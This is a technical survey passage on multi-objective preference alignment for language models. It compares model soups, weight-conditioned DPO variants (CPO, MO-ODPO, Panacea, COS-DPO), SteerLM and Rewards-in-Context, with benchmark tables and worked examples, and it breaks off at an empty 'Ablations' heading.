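Parameter averaging depends on the models staying close together. Rame and colleagues note that linear mode connectivity breaks down for networks trained from scratch. A shared starting point is not sufficient either. *LEMUR* (2026) describes a test in which two controllers for a simulated running robot started with the same parameters and were trained on different rewards. Averaging them gave no adequate compromise, even though the rewards differed only in weighting the same two objectives 60/40 and 40/60.

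Models can behave identically and still have parameters that average badly. Attention layers multiply a query matrix by a key matrix, so reversing the sign of both leaves the output unchanged. When Shi and colleagues reversed both signs in the last two layers of one model, its soups became noticeably worse. MOD is unaffected because it depends only on the models' outputs. Fine-tuning from a common reference is unlikely to flip signs in this way, though.

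The type of fine-tuning also matters. *DivMerge* (2025) attributes significant losses in merging to LoRA adapters, whereas full fine-tuning makes sparser changes that interfere less. Rame and colleagues still got good Pareto fronts with LoRA.

DPO itself may make separately trained models easier to combine. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) shows that the gradient for a pair is the difference between the gradients of its two answers, so the contributions of shared tokens largely cancel. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin also stop contributing. In GPT-2 models with up to 355 million parameters, interference between the updates for two tasks was 11 to 35 times lower with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. This result does not extend to pairs that the two objectives rank in opposite order, where their gradients are exact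 opposites.

*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) addresses interference before merging by training each model on a mixture of all the data that favours one objective, rather than on that objective alone. This keeps the parameter changes compatible, but probably narrows the range of trade-offs because no model specializes fully.

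## One model that takes the preference weights as input

DPO soups and MOD combine models that each learned a single objective, so training never covers the mixtures that users ask for. A weight-conditioned model takes the preference weights as input and is trained on mixtures, so one training run gives a model that can produce different trade-offs on request. The main risk is that the model responds only weakly to the weights, as happened in several experiments.

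### The conditioned loss

Let $\pi_\theta(y|x,w)$ be the probability of answer $y$ when the model receives both the prompt $x$ and the weights $w$. At each training step, the developer samples $w$ from a distribution $p$, gives it to the model and computes the loss for those weights. With weighted-loss DPO, this amounts to

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\left[\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|\cdot,w);\,\mathcal{D}_i\big)\right].$$

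A sufficiently flexible network can give a different distribution over answers for each $w$. Minimizing the average loss then minimizes the loss for almost every $w$, so the conditioned model matches the separately trained ones. Zhong and colleagues use this argument to prove that one conditioned model can recover the whole Pareto front. In this ideal case, the distribution used to sample $w$ doesn't matter as long as it covers every region of weights.

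A network with limited capacity has to compromise between weight vectors, and the ones sampled more often in training count for more. Lee and colleagues formalize this by comparing two hypothetical models. Suppose 20% of the sampled weights are hard to satisfy. If one model's weighted reward is 0.1 higher than the other's on the remaining 80% and 0.1 lower on the hard ones, its average is 0.06 higher. Training therefore favors it, although users with the hard weights get worse answers.

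The model may also ignore the weights. For the earlier 90%/20% pair, with $\beta=1$ and an even reference, a separate model trained with a helpfulness weight of 1 favors A by 9 to 1, and one trained with a weight of 0 favors B by 4 to 1. A single model that ignores the weights minimizes the loss for the average weight vector. If the weights are sampled symmetrically, it favors A by 1.2 to 1 at every setting, so its front is a single point.

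Sharing one model across weight vectors can also improve results, because what the model learns at one weight vector carries over to nearby ones. On BeaverTails with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhong and colleagues' conditioned model reached a better Pareto front than eleven separately trained models, which they attribute to transfer between objectives. They trained all the models with reinforcement learning, so the result does not show whether sharing helps with DPO.

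*Controllable Preference Optimization* (CPO; Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) and *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (MO-ODPO; Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) put the desired preferences in the prompt. Panacea (Zhong and colleagues) and *Conditional Language Policy* (CLP; Wang, 2024) build the preference weights into the network's parameters. *COS-DPO* (2024) uses the preference weights to mask a learned prefix.

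| Method | What the model receives | Training signal | Fully offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Target levels in the prompt | DPO on stored answers, ranked by fit to the levels | Yes |
| MO-ODPO | Weights in the prompt | DPO on new answers, ranked by weighted reward | No |
| Panacea with DPO | Weights as singular values of an adapter | Weighted-loss DPO | Yes |
| CLP | Weights as mixing proportions for parameters | Reinforcement learning on the weighted reward | No |
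| COS-DPO | Weights as a mask on a prefix | Multi-objective DPO loss | Yes |

### Target levels in the prompt: CPO

A CPO prompt begins with tags that request a level for one or more objectives, such as a helpfulness of 5. A level is the score the answer should get on an objective, whereas a weight is the objective's importance relative to the others. The answer should score as high as possible on objectives without a tag.

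Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on answers whose prompts carry tags with the answers' own scores. The second is DPO with the tagged prompts. For each prompt, Guo and colleagues choose levels $c_i$ for some objectives and rank the stored answers by

$$R(y) = \sum_i \omega_i\, g_i(y), \qquad g_i(y) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|s_i(y) - c_i| & \text{if the prompt sets a level for objective } i,\\ s_i(y) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

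where $s_i(y)$ is the answer's score, $\omega_i$ weights the objectives and $\lambda_i$ sets the penalty for missing a level. The higher-ranked answer in each pair becomes the preferred one. Guo and colleagues used $\lambda_i = 0.5$ and equal $\omega_i$.

The four answers in the earlier table have helpfulness and truthfulness scores of A (5, 3), B (4, 3), C (4, 5) and D (2, 1). If the prompt requests a helpfulness of 5 and leaves truthfulness open, the rule ranks them C, A, B, D. If it requests a helpfulness of 2 instead, the order is C, B, A, D. Only A and B change places, because one point of truthfulness is worth twice as much as one point of distance from the requested level. If the prompt requests D's helpfulness and truthfulness, D comes first, and DPO trains the model to prefer the worst answer.

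Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 120,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and UltraSafety. They built UltraSafety themselves, with 3,000 harmful instructions and four answers to each. The table shows the scores, from 1 to 10, that GPT-4 gave answers to MT-Bench's two-turn questions at each requested helpfulness level.

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
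| Supervised stage only | 4.48 | 5.55 | 6.11 | 6.50 | 6.63 |
| Supervised stage, then ordinary DPO | 6.46 | 6.53 | 6.51 | 6.81 | 6.83 |
| Supervised stage, then DPO with levels | 1.29 | 2.12 | 5.33 | 6.87 | 6.92 |

Ordinary DPO removed most of the control gained in the supervised stage, while DPO with levels widened the range of control. Most of the added range is worse answers, though. A user who accepts less helpfulness usually wants something in return, and the level alone does not specify what.

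CPO's main result is an average of 7.69 across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 6.38 for DPO on the same data, but CPO's average takes each benchmark's score from a different setting of the tags. The table shows each setting on all three benchmarks, along with Curry-DPO, which trains on the objectives in separate rounds.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
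|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| CPO, helpfulness at 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| CPO, honesty at 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, harmlessness at 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

No single tag setting beats Curry-DPO on average. Reaching 7.69 requires knowing the kind of prompt in advance and setting the tag to match, and the baselines did not have that information. The comparison also has no run with all three tags at 5, which would be the natural default. That setting worked well in one example, where the prompt asked how to hide money from the police. With helpfulness and honesty at 5, the model listed offshore accounts and shell companies. With harmlessness at 5 as well, it warned against the idea and suggested legal ways to manage wealth.

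Guo and colleagues also found that a larger $\lambda$ made the model follow the requested levels more closely, but beyond a point the answers got worse. They note that users could request harmful answers, since a low harmlessness level is a valid input. Their model scored 1.56 on harmlessness at the lower setting and 7.64 at the higher one.

CPO needs a score on every objective for every answer. Gupta and colleagues see this as its main practical limitation, because preference datasets for different objectives usually cover different answers.

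### New answers ranked by weighted reward: MO-ODPO

MO-ODPO creates its own pairs during training, so it needs a reward model for each objective instead of a dataset scored on all of them. Each step works as follows:

1. Sample weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to one, and round them to one decimal place.
2. Write the objectives' names and weights at the start of the prompt, which gives a longer prompt $x'$.
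3. Have the current model write two answers to $x'$.
4. Score both answers with each reward model, using the original prompt, and add up the scores in proportion to the weights.
5. Label the answer with the higher total as $y^+$ and the other as $y^-$, and take a step on the DPO loss with $x'$ as the prompt.

This loses some of DPO's simplicity because training now requires generating text and running reward models, but it still avoids PPO's value function and policy updates. The benefit is that the pairs always reflect what the model currently writes.

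Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 with $\beta = 0.01$, on helpfulness and harmlessness from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and on quality and factual consistency for Reddit summaries. They compared the models at 11 weightings with four baselines, using similar compute. MO-ODPO's Pareto front lay outside those of rewarded soups, reinforcement learning with the same weights in the prompt, and Rewards-in-Context, whose prompts specify scores instead of weights. Soups of models each trained with online DPO on one objective scored highest on the individual rewards and had the widest front, but MO-ODPO did better in between.

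Gemini 1.0 Ultra also judged 1,000 answers at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A method won a comparison only if it was better on one objective and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than the baselines'. The closest competitor was reinforcement learning with weights in the prompt, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from conditioning on the weights and not from the DPO loss.

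The model took time to become steerable. On the summaries, its front was short after one epoch and widened considerably with further training. Rewards-in-Context had a wide front early on, but it then stopped improving.

### Weights inside the parameters: Panacea and CLP

Panacea puts the weights into a LoRA adapter. It writes the matrix that the adapter adds to each frozen weight matrix $W_0$ as a sum of rank-one matrices, each the product of two vectors $u_j$ and $v_j$ multiplied by a number called a singular value. Eight of these numbers are learned as usual. The rest are the preference weights, multiplied by a learned scale $s$:

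$$W(w) = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{8}\sigma_j\,u_j v_j^\top + s\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_{8+i}\,v_{8+i}^\top$$

For each batch, the developer samples preference weights $w$, inserts them into every adapted matrix and trains on the loss for those weights. The vectors, the eight singular values and the scales are trainable. With a DPO loss, this is weighted-loss DPO with a new $w$ for every batch, and it needs only the stored preference pairs.

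Because the formula is linear in $w$ and the preference weights sum to one, $W(w)$ is exactly the weighted average of the matrices that Panacea uses when all the weight is on one objective. Panacea is therefore a soup whose ingredients differ only by one rank-one matrix per objective in each layer. Unlike an ordinary soup, it is trained at the mixtures themselves, so training can correct an average that scores badly.

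The scale $s$ turned out to be essential. The ordinary singular values ranged from about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$, so unscaled preference weights would be far larger. Zhong and colleagues tried fixed scales from 1 down to $10^{-5}$, and all gave much worse fronts than learning a separate scale for each matrix.

Only some of Panacea's results use DPO. The table shows hypervolumes with linear scalarization for the helpfulness–harmlessness task and for a version with conciseness as a third objective. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

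| Task and starting model | Training | Soup | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objectives, Llama 1 | DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| Two objectives, Llama 2 | DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |
| Three objectives, Llama 2 | DPO | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Two objectives, Llama 1 | Reinforcement learning | 517 | 915 |
| Two objectives, Llama 2 | Reinforcement learning | 519 | 840 |
| Three objectives, Llama 2 | Reinforcement learning | 13,519 | 17,097 |

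Panacea improved on soups by 1% to 6% with DPO, compared with 26% to 77% with reinforcement learning. The claimed order-of-magnitude improvement comes from a third set of experiments, which used supervised fine-tuning on up to ten chat styles. Tchebycheff scalarization gave slightly lower hypervolumes than the weighted sum in both two-objective DPO tests.

The DPO rows also use a different measure. Zhong and colleagues counted the held-out pairs on which the implicit reward ranks the two answers correctly, rather than scoring generated answers. As with RACO's margins, a method can push this front outward only by doing better on the pairs whose labels agree. The test cannot show whether users would get better answers.

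Lee and colleagues reimplemented Panacea with reinforcement learning on Llama-2-7B, and it did worse than rewarded soups on all three objective pairs. On BeaverTails helpfulness and harmlessness, its hypervolume was 7.7, against 8.8 for rewarded soups. For Panacea, they tuned only the learning rate, so the disagreement may reflect differences in set-up.

CLP keeps separate parameters for each objective, mixes them in proportion to the weights and trains the mixtures on sampled weights. Gupta and colleagues report that objectives can share some of these parameters with little loss of performance, and that also adding the weights to the prompt can improve steerability. Wang found that CLP's models Pareto-dominated existing methods on two summarization datasets. Those models learned from reward scores by reinforcement learning, so the result is not evidence about DPO, although a developer could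 train the same architecture with a DPO loss. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the mechanisms of both CLP and Panacea to take the degree of risk sensitivity as input instead of preference weights.

### Weights as a mask on a prefix: COS-DPO

COS-DPO (conditioned one-shot DPO) makes the preference weights an input to a multi-objective DPO loss and trains once for the whole Pareto front. For language models, it uses Hyper Prompt Tuning, which converts the weights into a mask over the embeddings of a prefix, the vectors that represent the first positions of the input. This passes continuous weights to the network without changing its architecture or writing the numbers as text.

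A second version also takes as input the temperature, which plays the role of $\beta$. This lets a developer decide after training how far to move from the original model, and so how much of that model's main objective to give up for the auxiliary ones. In theory, the optimum at one $\beta$ determines the optimum at another value $\beta'$, because changing $\beta$ to $\beta'$ multiplies the log ratio to the reference model by $\beta/\beta'$. But applying that rule token by token would require running two models and would bring back the errors of MOD, both of which a temperature-conditioned model avoids.

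*COS-DPO* evaluates its method on learning-to-rank, where a model orders lists of items, and on language-model alignment. It reports more complete fronts than its baselines with less training computation. *HyperDPO*, by Ren, Xiao and colleagues, describes what appears to be an earlier version built around a hypernetwork, a network that produces settings for another network.

### Which weights to sample

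Most of these methods sample weights from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how the samples spread. With two objectives, the shares are:

| $\alpha$ | Weights within 0.1 of either end | Weights between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

Gupta and colleagues got their best results with $\alpha = 1$ on HH-RLHF and $\alpha = 0.7$ on summaries. On HH-RLHF, a lower $\alpha$ produced a model that was either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, a higher $\alpha$ produced nearly the same trade-off regardless of the preference weights. Their reinforcement learning baseline with weights in the prompt also did best at these two values, so this sensitivity does not come from the DPO loss.

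Lee and colleagues similarly found, using PPO on HH-RLHF, that the right $\alpha$ depended on the pair of objectives. For helpfulness and harmlessness, $\alpha = 5$ was the best of three fixed settings. For helpfulness and humor, the same setting collapsed the front, and $\alpha = 0.5$ restored it. They therefore developed MAESTRO, a PPO method that shifts the distribution during training toward the weights with the lowest returns.

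The differences correspond to how often the objectives agree. In Lee and colleagues' measurements, the reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness ranked only 26% of answer pairs in the same order. The figure was 38% for helpfulness and humor on HH-RLHF, and 44% for the quality and faithfulness of summaries. When objectives conflict on most pairs, even moderate weights change which answer is better, and the model needs training on moderate weights to learn a gradual change. When objectives agree more often, moderate weights rarely change the ranking, so the model may need extreme weights to learn to respond to them. This explanation rests on three objective pairs, and Gupta and colleagues used different reward models. But a developer can measure agreement before training, which takes less compute than a search over $\alpha$.

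### Why ranking alone may not spread the front

Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO on Llama-2-7B with LoRA because they had no code they could run in their setting. They kept its loss, method of making pairs and prompt template, rescaled the rewards as the original does, and searched over three learning rates, three values of $\alpha$ and two of $\beta$. On BeaverTails, the Pareto front stayed collapsed for both helpfulness–harmlessness and helpfulness–humor. Training for up to four epochs improved the scores slightly but did not spread them out.

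MO-ODPO's labels offer one possible reason. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the first answer's advantages over the second on the two rewards, and let $w$ be the weight on the first objective. The first answer wins if $w\Delta_1 + (1-w)\Delta_2 > 0$. If both advantages are positive, it wins at every weight. If $\Delta_1$ is positive and $\Delta_2$ is negative, it wins only when

$$w > \frac{|\Delta_2|}{|\Delta_1| + |\Delta_2|}.$$

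| $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_2$ | First answer wins when |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | $w > 0.50$ |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | $w > 0.91$ |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Always |

Two weights give different labels only for pairs whose threshold lies between those weights. If the model's answers hardly differ on one objective, as in the second row, almost every sampled weight gives the same label, so training teaches the model little about responding to the weights.

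In the third row, the weighted advantage rises from 0.1 at $w=0$ to 0.5 at $w=1$. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the advantage, so it pushes the model five times as hard at $w=1$ as at $w=0$. MO-ODPO ignores the size and gives the pair the same label at every $w$. The labels are also deterministic, whereas the derivation of DPO assumes Bradley–Terry noise, so the loss keeps widening the gap between the two answers however small the advantage is.

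Conditioned weighted-loss DPO, as in Panacea, uses one label per objective. When the labels for a pair conflict, the loss is minimized at $\sigma(z) = w$, so the target changes gradually with the weight instead of jumping at a threshold. When the labels agree, the target is the same at every weight.

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to their setting rather than the method. Gupta and colleagues used a larger model, trained all its parameters and trained for longer, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the spread depends mainly on how steerable the starting model already is. Two of their other findings complicate this explanation. First, they report that helpfulness and harmlessness rank 74% of answer pairs in opposite orders, so many labels should change with the weights, unless the advantage on one objective is usually much larger or the measurement mixed answers to different prompts.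 Second, MAESTRO reached a wide front from the same starting model, with the same kind of adapter and with weights in the prompt. On HH-RLHF, PPO with a fixed $\alpha$ of 5 also did so for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the shifting distribution is not the whole explanation. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to follow the weights, and labels that record only the order of the answers remain a plausible cause of the failure.

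A small change to the loss would test this. A developer could include each pair in both orders, weighted by the Bradley–Terry probabilities $\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$ and $\sigma(s_2 - s_1)$, instead of giving it one certain label. Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the answers' weighted scores. The minimum is then at $z = s_1 - s_2$, the correct gap under the weighted reward, which varies with the weights even when one answer is better on both objectives. The reward models already supply the scores, so this adds almost no compute. If missing information about the size of the advantage causes the collapse, this change should widen the front on the same Llama-2-7B model.

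## Supervised fine-tuning on answers labelled with their scores

Reward-conditioned fine-tuning keeps each answer's scores, whereas MO-ODPO's labels record only which of two answers has the higher weighted reward. The developer scores every answer in a dataset on each objective, writes the scores into the prompt, and trains the model to reproduce the answer with the ordinary next-token loss. A user who wants a helpful and harmless answer then asks for high scores on both. As in CPO, whose supervised stage works this way, one model covers all the trade-offs, and the user specifies scores in the prompt instead of weights.

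### What the model learns

Let $s(x,y)$ be the list of scores for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The loss over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x,\, s(x,y))\big].$$

It is smallest when the model, given a prompt and a set of scores, produces answers in the proportions in which they occur in the data among answers with those scores. By Bayes' rule,

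$$\pi(y \mid x, s) \;\propto\; p_{\mathcal{D}}(y \mid x)\; P(s \mid x, y),$$

where $p_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset and $P(s|x,y)$ is the probability that the scorer gives $y$ the scores $s$.

Suppose the dataset contains the three possible answers to the earlier prompt in proportion to their probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. A model trained on exact scores gives the third answer every time a user requests a 2. DPO's optimum gives it 34% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 66% at $\beta=0.5$. DPO reweights all the answers, while requesting a score limits the model to answers with that score. The rarer those answers are, the further the model moves from the data as a whole. Requesting a 2 gives a KL divergence of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, compared with 1.1 for DPO at $\beta=0.5$.

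Training needs neither pairs of answers nor a frozen reference model, and bad answers are useful because they show the model what a low score looks like. But like CPO, and unlike weighted-loss DPO, training needs a score on every objective for every answer, so reward models have to fill any gaps in the labels.

The scores also have to mean the same thing for every prompt. Preference pairs leave a per-prompt constant in the reward undetermined. This makes no difference in DPO or multi-objective PPO, but here the constant becomes part of the label. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a reward model learned from pairs, an answer scored 4 for one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer scored 2 for another. The paper's own reward model avoids the problem because it learns to predict annotators' ratings, which use a fixed scale.

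### SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, presented this kind of training as a simpler alternative to RLHF. Their method has four steps:

1. Train an attribute prediction model on Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations with human ratings. Given a prompt and an answer, it writes out a score from 0 to 9 for each of seven attributes, including quality, helpfulness, humor and toxicity.
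2. Use that model to label the answers in other datasets, and to relabel Open Assistant itself, since human raters are noisy and apply different standards.
3. Train the language model on all the answers, good and bad, with their predicted scores in the prompt.
4. Ask the trained model for answers with a quality of 9, score what it writes with the attribute prediction model, and train again on the new answers.

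The last step labels each answer with the scores it received, even if the prompt requested different ones. For example, if the prompt requests a 9 and the model's answer scores a 6, the model is trained on that answer with the label 6.

Dong and colleagues measured what each step added to a 43-billion-parameter model, testing it on 80 open-ended questions. GPT-4 scored the model's answers against ChatGPT 3.5's. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

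| Training | Score relative to ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|
| Open Assistant without scores in the prompt | 79.7% |
| Human scores in the prompt | 96.2% |
| Further training on 3,400 top-quality answers | 98.1% |
| Predicted scores in place of human ones | 102.7% |
| More data, mostly HH-RLHF | 103.7% |
| Resampled answers | 104.2% |

Most of the gain came from putting the scores in the prompt. Without them, the model imitates good and bad answers alike, so its 79.7% partly reflects training on unfiltered data. Guanaco, a 65-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained on only the best Open Assistant answers, reached 102.4%, so scoring the answers may not be much better than discarding the poor ones. Resampling added half a point, which is small for a test of 80 questions.

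These figures come from a single setting, with quality and helpfulness at 9 and every other attribute at 0, so they measure quality but not trade-offs. There is less evidence on how well the settings control the answers. On 100 prompts written to provoke bad behavior, raising the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 increased the average score from a toxicity classifier from 0.063 to 0.104, on a scale from 0 to 1. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.066. The effect of the humor setting was easier to see in the examples. Asked for a good way to spend a day, the model listed activities at low settings and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" at 9.

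*HelpSteer* (2023) revised the SteerLM recipe to use a scale from 0 to 4 and nine predicted attributes. SteerLM is still used as a baseline. For example, one comparison model in *Steerable by Design* (2026) has 2.8 billion parameters and takes SteerLM-style lists of attributes and levels as input.

### Enforcing the requested scores

Next-token training never checks whether the model's own answers get the scores that the user requested. Wang, Dong and colleagues name this as the main limitation of SteerLM and try to fix it in SteerLM 2.0. They start from the Bayes formula, with a supervised model in place of the data distribution, and write $a$ for the requested scores:

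$$\pi^*(y \mid x, a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(a \mid x, y)$$

Conditioning on the requested scores $a$ gives the exact solution behind DPO with $\log P(a|x,y)$ in place of $r/\beta$, so the reference model appears here too. If the scorer's errors on different attributes are independent, $\log P(a|x,y)$ is a sum of one term per attribute, all weighted equally. The user then controls the trade-off only by choosing the requested score levels.

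Wang, Dong and colleagues use a reward model that predicts a single number per attribute, and they get $P(a|x,y)$ from it by assuming that scores are spread around the prediction. Their formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.4 points in the middle of the 0-to-4 scale. The spread acts much like $\beta$, since a wider spread makes the model less strict about matching the requested scores.

Training then uses ten answers per prompt, sampled from the original SteerLM model. Each answer gets a target share proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,P(a|x,y)$ divided by the sampling model's probability for that answer. Its current share is calculated the same way from the model in training. The update raises the probability of answers whose target share exceeds their current share and lowers the others. Training therefore compares good and bad answers to the same prompt directly, as DPO does.

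The researchers compared the methods on Llama 3 70B, whereas most of the evidence on multi-objective DPO comes from far smaller models. All the methods used the same HelpSteer2 ratings or a reward model trained on them.

| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.96 | 0.603 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.632 | 41.8 |
| DPO, then DPO on new answers | 8.09 | 0.633 | 42.5 |
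| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 did best on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, but the researchers also used that benchmark to choose which checkpoints to keep. DPO did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. On Arena Hard, the confidence intervals extend more than two points on each side, so the ranking is uncertain. The researchers again ran the SteerLM models at only one setting. Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so there is almost no trade-off between them.

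Staying near the reference model may matter in practice. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reimplements SteerLM and reports that its answers had a very high perplexity, a sign that the model had drifted far from the supervised model it was meant to improve, while DPO stayed close. The reimplementation differs from the original SteerLM in its details, so the result may not hold for the original.

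### Directional Preference Alignment

A user can request scores that no answer could get. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. A helpful summary of the play may not fit into so few words, and a model trained on achieved scores has no examples of how to respond to such a request. In the earlier four-answer example, no answer matches a request for 5 on both helpfulness and truthfulness.

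Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) puts a direction in reward space into the prompt instead of target scores. The direction is a list of numbers $v$ whose squares sum to one, and the model should maximize $v_1 r_1 + v_2 r_2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answer's scores. Every direction has a best available answer, so no request is infeasible. The numbers in $v$ can be negative. With $v = (0.8, -0.6)$ on helpfulness and verbosity, an answer that scores 70 and 60 gets $56 - 36 = 20$, while a shorter one that scores 60 and 40 gets $48 - 24 = 24$ and is preferred. With $v = (1, 0)$, the longer answer is preferred.

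Wang, Lin and colleagues fit one reward model to HelpSteer and UltraFeedback ratings. For each prompt they sample five directions, have the current model write 16 answers per direction, and keep the one with the highest combined reward. They then fine-tune on the kept answers, with the direction included in the prompt, and repeat the procedure for four rounds. In the first round, a SteerLM model writes the answers because an ordinary supervised model cannot follow directions yet. Each round starts again from the supervised model and uses prompts that the answering model has not seen in training.

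DPA is still supervised, because the model only imitates selected answers. But it is more like MO-ODPO than SteerLM, since it samples new answers and uses only their ranking. Selecting from 16 answers limits how far one round can move the model. For a given direction, the KL divergence between the distribution of selected answers and the model that generated them is at most $\ln 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.8$, whatever the scale of the rewards.

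Wang, Lin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPA and compared it with Zephyr-β, which other researchers had trained with DPO from the same supervised model. On 2,000 held-out prompts, DPA's front dominated DPO, SteerLM and the supervised model, but the reward model that scored this test had also selected DPA's training answers. When GPT-4 judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2, DPA still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. The researchers attribute this to differences between the reward model's preferences and GPT-4's. Unlike Zephyr-β, DPA offers control over answer length. The researchers also warn that a reward model that does not recognize harmful content could lead DPA to produce it.

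### Rewards-in-Context

Rewards-in-Context (RiC), by Yang and colleagues, again uses requested scores, but unlike SteerLM it aims to reach the Pareto front. It has two training stages and a rule for converting a user's weights into scores to request.

In the offline stage, reward models score every answer in the dataset on each objective. Yang and colleagues standardize the scores and write them after the prompt, to one decimal place, with a text marker before each score to identify its objective. They train on all the answers with the next-token loss. For the helpful-assistant task, they train Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF for 20,000 steps, starting directly from the base model. They argue that SteerLM's whole-number scores, which have about ten levels, could make it harder for a model to generalize to scores above those in its data.

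Few answers in HH-RLHF score highly on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the online stage has the model write more of them:

1. Sample 20,000 prompts from the training set.
2. For each prompt, request the maximum score on every objective except one, and a random score on the remaining one. With two objectives, these targets lie along the top and right edges of the range of possible scores.
3. Have the model write an answer to each prompt, and score the answers with the reward models.
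4. Discard an answer if it is at or below the 0.7-quantile on every objective. The 0.7-quantile is the score that 70% of answers do not exceed.
5. Add answers from the original dataset that pass the same filter, half as many as the number of new ones, and train for 4,000 steps at a lower learning rate, with the achieved scores as labels.

An answer passes the filter if it is good on at least one objective, so the filter becomes weaker as objectives are added. With two unrelated objectives, it discards $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ of answers drawn from the distribution that set the thresholds, and with three it discards 34%. A very helpful but very harmful answer always passes, which makes sense if the goal is to cover the ends of the front.

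The online stage samples from the model and scores the samples with the reward models, so only the first stage is strictly offline. RiC still needs no value function or policy-gradient updates. Yang and colleagues ran two online rounds for the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness and for one of the summary tasks, and used only the offline stage for the other tasks.

### From weights to requested scores

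Users give RiC preference weights, which it has to convert into scores. Write each requested score as a fraction $z_i$ of the way from the lowest score to the highest:

$$R_i = r_i^{\min} + z_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min})$$

The obvious choice is the linear mapping, $z_i = w_i$. Yang and colleagues instead choose the fractions by solving a small optimization problem:

$$\max_{z}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \le 1$$

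The constraint is a guess at the shape of the front. With two objectives and $p=2$ it is a quarter circle, and the solution is $z_i = w_i/\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. As $p$ goes to infinity it becomes a square, in which both objectives can reach their maximum together, so the solution is to request the maximum on everything regardless of the weights. That would make the weights useless. Yang and colleagues therefore adjust the constraint by hand, so that objectives with a below-average weight get less:

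$$z_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_i \ge 1/n,\\ n\,w_i & \text{if } w_i < 1/n.\end{cases}$$

RiC uses this $p=\infty$ mapping by default. Suppose two objectives have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and scores range from −2 to 2. The requested score for the first objective is the maximum, 2.0, because its weight is above one half. The second weight is below one half, so the requested score is $2 \times 0.2 \times 4 - 2 = -0.4$. The table compares the three mappings on the same range.

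| Weights | Linear | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.83 and 0.83 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.2 and −1.2 | 1.88 and −1.03 | 2.0 and −0.4 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 |

The first row shows the flaw in the linear mapping. A user who cares equally about both objectives requests an answer that is average on each, and a well-trained model will give that answer.

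The last row shows a problem that all three mappings share. In a weighted sum, a weight of zero means the user is indifferent to an objective, but RiC turns it into a request for the lowest score. This makes no difference if the objectives always conflict, but many prompts have answers that are both helpful and harmless. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller under a fake identity. With no weight on harmlessness, the model lists the fake documents to obtain. With equal weights, it describes an ordinary job application, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it replies that it doesn't understand the question. CPO avoids the problem by letting users leave an objective out.

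### Ablations

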